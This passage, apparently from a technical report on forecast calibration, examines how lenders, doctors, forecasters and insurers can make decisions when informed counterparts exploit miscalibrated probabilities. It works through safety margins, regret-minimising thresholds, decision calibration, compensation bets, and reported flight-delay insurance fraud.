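| Whether each repair works | 0.57 | 0.46 |

Recalibration removes all the profit of a counterpart who always bets on failure. But it removes only about a fifth of the profit of one who knows whether each repair worked, because the agent still cannot tell.

Calibration can help more when the agent may refuse a deal. If the agent earns 1 for a successful repair and loses 1 for a failure, it should accept only jobs with a success probability above 50%. If it estimates that probability at 73% when the true rate is 35%, it accepts every job and loses an average of 0.30 per job. A calibrated estimate of 35% would lead it to refuse them all and lose nothing.

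A customer could then offer 2 for each success and keep the penalty at 1. The threshold falls to one-third, so the recalibrated agent accepts, expecting to earn 2 × 0.35 − 0.65 = 0.05 per job. If the customer knows which jobs are hard and sends only those with a 20% chance of success, the agent loses an average of 0.40 per job.

In a real negotiation, the counterpart has other advantages, such as being able to argue the agent into a different estimate or a worse price. To measure how much calibration helps there, researchers would need to run the same agent against the same informed counterparts, with and without recalibrated estimates, and compare its losses.

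## Deciding and compensating when forecasts remain imperfect

Even after recalibration, a model's probabilities can be wrong for the cases that an informed adversary selects. A decision-maker can allow for this by requiring a safety margin before acting on a forecast, or the forecast's supplier can compensate people who lose by trusting it. A margin costs money when nobody is cheating, and adversaries can exploit the compensation too.

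### Adding a safety margin

The lender in the earlier examples earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default, so it approves applicants whose risk is below 25%. Suppose it learns that its forecasts may be too low by up to 10 percentage points. A worst-case rule adds 10 points to every forecast, so the lender approves only applicants with a forecast risk below 15%.

The table shows the lender's total profit in three situations. In the first two, 600 applicants have a forecast of 10% and 400 have a forecast of 20%.

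| Who applies | Approve below 25% | Approve below 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary applicants, with correct forecasts | 440 | 360 |
| Applicants who all default 10 points more often than stated | 40 | 120 |
| 1,000 applicants from a broker, with a forecast of 20% and a true risk of 30% | −200 | 0 |

The margin costs the lender 80 when applicants are ordinary and saves it 200 when the broker is active. If each month is entirely one or the other, the margin saves the lender money overall when the broker is active in more than two months out of seven.

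Lenders often receive both kinds of applicant. If a share s of the applicants with forecast v come from the broker, the average risk at that forecast is v + 0.10s, so the lender should approve these applicants when v is below 0.25 − 0.10s. With 30% of applicants from the broker, the best threshold is 22%. The full margin of 0.10 is right only if nearly all applicants near the threshold come from the broker, or if the lender cannot afford the loss.

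The 10-point limit must also hold for the cases the adversary selects. The first broker's clients had a forecast of 10% but defaulted 30% of the time, so a lender with a 15% threshold would still approve them all. To cover a 20-point error, the lender would have to lower the threshold to 5% and reject everyone with a 10% forecast. Multicalibration can provide such a limit for the groups it covers.

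### Minimising regret

The worst-case rule accounts for the lender's losses but not the profit it gives up by refusing good applicants. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, account for both by measuring regret, which is how much less a decision-maker earns with a given threshold than with the best threshold in hindsight. Their rule picks the threshold that minimizes worst-case regret over every population and every model whose error at each stated probability is at most α.

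For the lender, the table gives the largest average loss or missed profit per applicant when the error is at most 10 points.

| Threshold | Loss on approvals | Missed profit, if forecasts are never too high | Missed profit, if they can be too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 25% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

Rothblum and Yona allow errors in both directions, so their rule leaves the lender's threshold at 25%, where the worst-case regret is 0.4. A threshold of 15% would double that regret, because the lender might refuse people with a stated risk of just over 15% and a true risk of 5%. If the lender knew that its forecasts were never too high, the same reasoning would give a threshold of 20%.

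For an ordinary threshold t below 50% and an error limit α of up to 50 points, their formula gives a new threshold of

t if α ≤ t, 2t − α if t < α < 2t, and 0 if α ≥ 2t.

The lender's threshold therefore moves only when the error can exceed 25 points. Refusing a loan can cost the lender at most 1 in missed profit, because no borrower's risk is below zero, but a bad loan can cost up to 3. Beyond 25 points, the possible loss keeps growing while the missed profit does not. With a limit of 30 points, the threshold falls to 20%. Lower thresholds have the same worst-case regret, and the formula gives the highest of them. If the 30 points limit only the expected calibration error (ECE), the threshold falls to 10%, because some forecasts could then be off by much more than 30 points.

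The rule matters more when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. Suppose treating a patient who needs it does 19 times as much good as unnecessary treatment does harm, so a doctor should treat patients whose risk is above 5%. If forecasts can be off by 6 percentage points, the doctor should treat anyone with a stated risk above 4%. If they can be off by 10 points, the doctor should treat everybody.

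Rothblum and Yona tested the rule on 2,159 patients with brain injuries, 23% of whom died within six months. When they trained a model on little data, the more cautious threshold improved decisions. With more data, allowing for a large error made decisions worse. A threshold based on the model's largest error also often made decisions worse, even though they had measured that error on the test data. The largest errors occurred among the few high-risk patients, so the rule overrode useful forecasts for low-risk ones.

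Their most relevant test for selection concerned hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. They trained a model without data on which patients had suffered from hypoxia, and it was much less well calibrated for those patients. At some treatment thresholds, a doctor would have done better to ignore the model and treat everyone or no one. Allowing for an ECE of 0.2 effectively removed this harm. The published version, *Decision-Making Under Miscalibration* (2023), presents the rule as a way to protect demographic groups when the decision-maker knows only a limit on the error within them. A lender could use it the same way for groups a broker might select.

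### What a partial guarantee rules out

Sometimes the decision-maker doesn't know how large the forecast errors can be, but knows that they cancel out in certain ways. In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues work out how to act on such a guarantee. They describe the guarantee as a list of tests, each of which gives a weight to every possible forecast. The forecasts pass a test if their errors, multiplied by these weights, average to zero.

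The decision-maker then considers every set of true frequencies under which the forecasts would pass the tests. The best rule earns the most on average under the least favourable of these sets.

For example, a model might give half the applicants a 10% risk and the other half 30%, and the lender might know only that the overall average of 20% is right. The table shows the lender's average profit per applicant in three of the possible realities.

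| True default rates in the two halves | Approve only the 10% half | Approve everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 20% and 20% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 40% and 0% | −0.3 | 0.2 |

The lender could lose 0.3 per applicant by trusting the individual forecasts, but would earn 0.2 in every case by approving everyone. The cautious choice here is therefore to approve more applicants, whereas a safety margin would lead the lender to approve fewer.

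For a general list of tests, Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best rule has two steps. Let V(p) be the most the decision-maker could earn if the true probability were p. For the lender, this is 1 − 4p or zero, whichever is larger. For each forecast v, the decision-maker first finds the probability p that minimises

V(p) + p × s(v),

where s(v) is a weighted sum of the tests' values at v. A separate calculation sets the weights so that the resulting probabilities pass all the tests. The decision-maker then takes the best action for p instead of v.

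The calculation is much simpler when the guarantee comes from recalibrating in bands, as many standard methods do. The decision-maker should treat every forecast in a band as the band's average. If the forecasts between 20% and 30% average 23%, the lender should approve everyone in that band, including people with a forecast of 29%.

### When to trust the forecast

Once forecasts reach a level of calibration called decision calibration, the best rule is to trust them. For each action, the average forecast must match the actual frequency among the cases where that action looks best. The lender has two actions, so it needs only two checks, one on everyone with a forecast below 25% and one on everyone else.

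Suppose 500 applicants have a forecast of 10%, another 500 have 20%, and everyone else is above the threshold. The forecasts pass the first check if 15% of the 1,000 default. The two groups' true rates could then be 10% and 20%, 15% each, or 30% and 0%. In each case, the lender earns 1,000 × (1 − 4 × 0.15) = 400 from approving all 1,000, because its profit depends only on the total number of defaults.

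The profit from trusting the forecasts therefore can't fall under any possible reality. One possibility is that every forecast is exactly right, and in that case no other rule would earn more, so no other rule has a better worst case. This remains true if the model passes additional tests. A model can also serve several decision-makers at once if it passes the checks for each of them.

Real forecasts pass these checks only approximately. Suppose each check allows an error of up to ε, measured as the share of cases in the group times the average gap. Kiyani and colleagues' argument then implies that trusting the forecasts costs the lender at most 4ε per applicant compared with the best cautious rule. If ε is 0.01, that is at most 40 units per 1,000 applicants.

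A lender that recalibrates in bands can achieve decision calibration by putting a band boundary exactly at its threshold. This takes far less data than calibrating every forecast value.

However, the result assumes the mix of applicants stays the same. If the true rates in the example are 30% and 0%, a broker can send only people with a 10% forecast, and the lender loses 0.2 on each. *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (Preciado, 2026) studies this problem in controllers that use forecasts to plan a machine's actions. Its method adds checks for a declared range of changes in how often different situations arise.

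In one simulation, two kinds of forecast correction kept the average error in the controller's expected payoff below 0.04 throughout the declared range. Uncorrected forecasts did not meet this limit anywhere in the range. A correction tailored to the controller's decisions reduced costs by 2.6%, less than the 3.2% reduction from a general-purpose one. The method assumes that outcomes in each situation stay the same, so it would not protect a lender from people who intend to default.

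### What caution cost in experiments

Kiyani and colleagues compared their cautious rule with trusting the forecasts on two public datasets. The tasks were to choose staffing for a bicycle-hire scheme from forecasts of daily demand and to choose how much to invest in Californian housing. The forecasts came from small neural networks trained to minimise squared error. This training makes the product of each forecast and its error average approximately zero, and the cautious rule used only this guarantee.

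They then altered the outcomes to find the worst case for each rule, while keeping the guarantee true. The table shows the average payoffs.

| Outcomes | Bicycles, trusting | Bicycles, cautious | Housing, trusting | Housing, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Worst for the cautious rule | 0.402 | 0.410 | 0.160 | 0.164 |
| Worst for trusting the forecasts | 0.393 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.166 |

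When the outcomes were unaltered, the cautious rule lowered the payoff by 2% for bicycles and 4% for housing. In the worst case for trusting the forecasts, it raised the payoff by 5% and 7%. On these figures, it does better overall only if that worst case occurs more than about 37% of the time for bicycles and 45% for housing. The results agree with the theory, but the differences are small and a real adversary would rarely have this much control over outcomes.

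Some models output a set of likely outcomes instead of a probability, with a guarantee that the set contains the true outcome in, say, 90% of cases. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) develops a similar rule for these models. The rule picks the action with the lowest worst-case risk, given the set and its error rate.

### Paying people when the forecast is wrong

Zhao and Ermon propose that the forecaster should bear the cost of wrong forecasts. Alice's even $6 bet that a medical product will fail, described earlier, serves this purpose. She gains $10 from the product if it works and loses $2 if it doesn't, so at the stated 50% chance she expects to gain $4.

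| | Product works | Product fails | Average at a 50% chance | Average at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice uses the product | $10 | −$2 | $4 | −$0.80 |
| Alice's bet | −$6 | $6 | $0 | $4.80 |
| Total | $4 | $4 | $4 | $4 |

Alice gets her $4 whatever happens, so she can act as if the forecast were correct. The bet works because its stake, $12, equals the difference between her two payoffs from the product. Anyone facing a yes-or-no outcome can find the right bet the same way without knowing the true probability.

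A lender that buys its forecasts from a credit-scoring firm could use this arrangement. For an applicant with a forecast of 20%, the lender would pay the firm 0.8 if the loan is repaid and receive 3.2 if the borrower defaults, so it would earn 0.2 either way. If a broker sends applicants with this forecast who actually default 35% of the time, the firm loses an average of 0.6 per loan. The bet moves the loss from the lender to the firm without reducing it, so it cannot help a lender that makes its own forecasts.

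### How customers can exploit the offer

If the forecaster accepts bets in both directions, anyone who knows whether the product will work can collect $6. Customers also choose their bets after seeing the forecast, so they can wait for forecasts they know are wrong.

Requiring Alice to use the product would not solve this. If she knows it will fail, she loses $2 by using it and collects $6, so she still comes out $4 ahead. The bet even encourages her to use a product she knows is useless. Similarly, an insured lender earns 0.2 per loan whoever applies, so it no longer has a reason to screen out a broker's clients.

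Zhao and Ermon's defence resembles the gap between a dealer's buying and selling prices. The forecaster states an interval, such as 50% ± 5 points, and every customer bets at the end of the interval that is worse for them. Alice then pays $6.60 if the product works and receives $5.40 if it fails, which leaves her with $3.40 either way. Each point added to the 5-point margin costs her another 12 cents.

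The forecaster widens its interval as its losses grow. Suppose it has accepted 100 bets with a stake of $12 each and lost $144, or 12 cents per dollar staked. If the interval was ±5 points, widening it to ±17 points would have reduced the loss to zero. If the forecaster had made money, it could narrow the interval. The algorithm applies this correction on top of any existing forecasting method. It keeps separate records for different ranges of the correction, which gives it low swap regret. The proof depends on this, since low ordinary regret alone would not be enough.

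### What the theorem guarantees

If no stake exceeds a fixed limit, the forecaster's average loss per bet tends to zero, however the outcomes occur and whatever the customers do. Its average profit also tends to zero, which stops it from protecting itself with needlessly wide intervals. After T bets, the square of the average gain or loss is at most a constant times

√(log T / T).

The limit on the forecaster's average loss falls slowly, and halving it takes somewhat more than 16 times as many bets. The total loss can keep growing in the meantime, since the theorem allows it to increase about eightfold when the number of bets increases 16-fold.

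The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the interval will stay narrow enough to be useful. At ±33 points, Alice's guaranteed outcome is no better than if she didn't use the product. If many customers know the outcomes in advance, the forecaster may be able to avoid losses only by offering bets that honest customers don't want.

If all its customers want protection against the same outcome, such as a late flight, the forecaster can raise the stated probability of that outcome instead of giving an interval. A forecaster with a fixed, multicalibrated model can also offer fair bets without losing on average, as long as customers choose their stakes using only the forecast and membership in the covered groups.

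### The flight-delay study

Zhao and Ermon simulated an airline that offers this kind of bet as delay insurance. They used the 2015 flight records of one large US airline and trained a neural network to predict whether a flight would be delayed by more than 20 minutes, given its airports and scheduled time. Each flight had 1,000 potential passengers, and the airline charged the highest price at which it could sell 300 tickets.

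Some passengers ignored delays, some trusted the airline's forecasts, and some assumed the worst. Only the last kind bought insurance. Suppose a cautious passenger values a trip at $300, would lose $400 from a delay, and has an alternative worth $100. Without insurance, the passenger plans for a delay and won't fly at any price. If the airline puts the risk of delay at 20%, it can offer to pay the passenger $320 if the flight is late and charge $80 if it is on time. The passenger then loses $80 either way, so the trip is worth $220 and they would pay up to $120 for a ticket.

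The insurance raised both the airline's ticket revenue and the combined benefit to the airline and its passengers. The paper shows these results only in plots, and the revenue figure leaves out gains and losses on the insurance itself. More importantly, no passenger in the simulation tried to exploit the offer, so the study is evidence that compensation benefits honest customers but not a test of the defence against dishonest ones.

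Real insurers have faced such customers. The South China Morning Post's *Flight delay insurance in China* reports that delay insurance has cost 20 to 30 yuan for a payout of 200 to 300 yuan. At these prices, a passenger gains on average if the chance of a qualifying delay is above 10%. On a flight with a 40% chance, 300 yuan of cover would pay out 90 yuan more than it costs, on average. One frequent traveller told the newspaper they would buy it when the route or the weather made a delay likely.

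In a more extreme case, reported by Chen (2020) in *Trending in China*, Nanjing police said a woman had claimed 3 million yuan for almost 900 delays. She picked flights that were often late, bought tickets with borrowed identity documents, and kept or cancelled the tickets depending on the weather. Many people online considered this a clever but legal gamble until the police added that she had fabricated proof of delays. Shine's *Police bust flight delay insurance scammers* describes a group accused of taking over 20 million yuan, partly by finding out in advance which flights would be late. Better forecasts for each flight would reduce the profit from choosing routes and watching the weather, but would not stop people from using false documents.

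### Tests of simpler algorithms

Zhao and Ermon also compared their algorithm with three simpler ones to check whether the forecaster needs such an elaborate correction. The first made no correction, the second aimed for low ordinary regret, and the third used whichever correction would have worked best so far. The tests used census records and images of handwritten digits, with 20 decision tasks.

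The forecaster's average loss usually approached zero within a reasonable number of bets with the full algorithm, but with the simpler ones it often did not, and the forecaster kept losing money. The intervals were mostly narrow and about equally wide under all four algorithms, so the better result did not come from charging customers more. These customers had randomly generated payoffs and were not trying to beat the forecaster, so a determined adversary might produce larger differences.

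### Choosing a remedy

A decision-maker who can influence the model should start by calibrating it on each side of the decision threshold, including within the groups that an adversary is likely to select. This loses less than refusing good cases. A safety margin makes sense for the remaining errors if the decision-maker can refuse cases and bound those errors. A betting audit can help find that bound.

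The lender could offer applicants within the margin, those with forecasts between 15% and 25%, a loan a quarter of the usual size instead of rejecting them. At a forecast of 20%, it would earn 0.05 on each correctly scored applicant and lose 0.05 on each of the broker's clients, compared with 0.2 in each case for a full-size loan. It would also learn how often these applicants default, so it could adjust the margin later.

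A decision-maker who sets prices can build the margin into them. The lender would have to earn about 1.62 on each repaid loan, instead of 1, to break even on borrowers who default 35% of the time. But a higher price may drive away the safest borrowers, just as a lower offer from an iBuyer puts off owners of good homes.

Compensation suits a forecaster that serves many separate customers, can verify the outcomes and learns them quickly. In credit scoring, outcomes arrive slowly. If the scoring firm insures 1,000 loans a month and sees no outcomes for a year, it can lose 7,200 to a broker who costs it 0.6 per loan before it can react. The firm should therefore limit its total stake on open loans, those whose outcomes it doesn't yet know, as well as its stake on each loan. With a total limit of 4,000 units, or 1,000 loans at a stake of 4, and a 20% forecast of default on each, it could lose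 at most 3,200 on open loans, even if every borrower defaulted.

The firm also has to consider how much its price can rise before honest customers leave. Suppose a share s of the insured loans go to borrowers whom the lenders know will default, while the rest default 20% of the time as forecast. To break even, the firm must quote a default probability of

s + (1 − s) × 0.20.

If 5% of the insured loans are certain to default (s = 5%), the quote is 24%, and an honest lender still earns 0.04 per insured loan. If s is 10%, the quote is 28%, and an honest lender would lose 0.12 by approving and insuring the loan. In this example, honest lenders stop benefiting from compensation once s exceeds about 6%.
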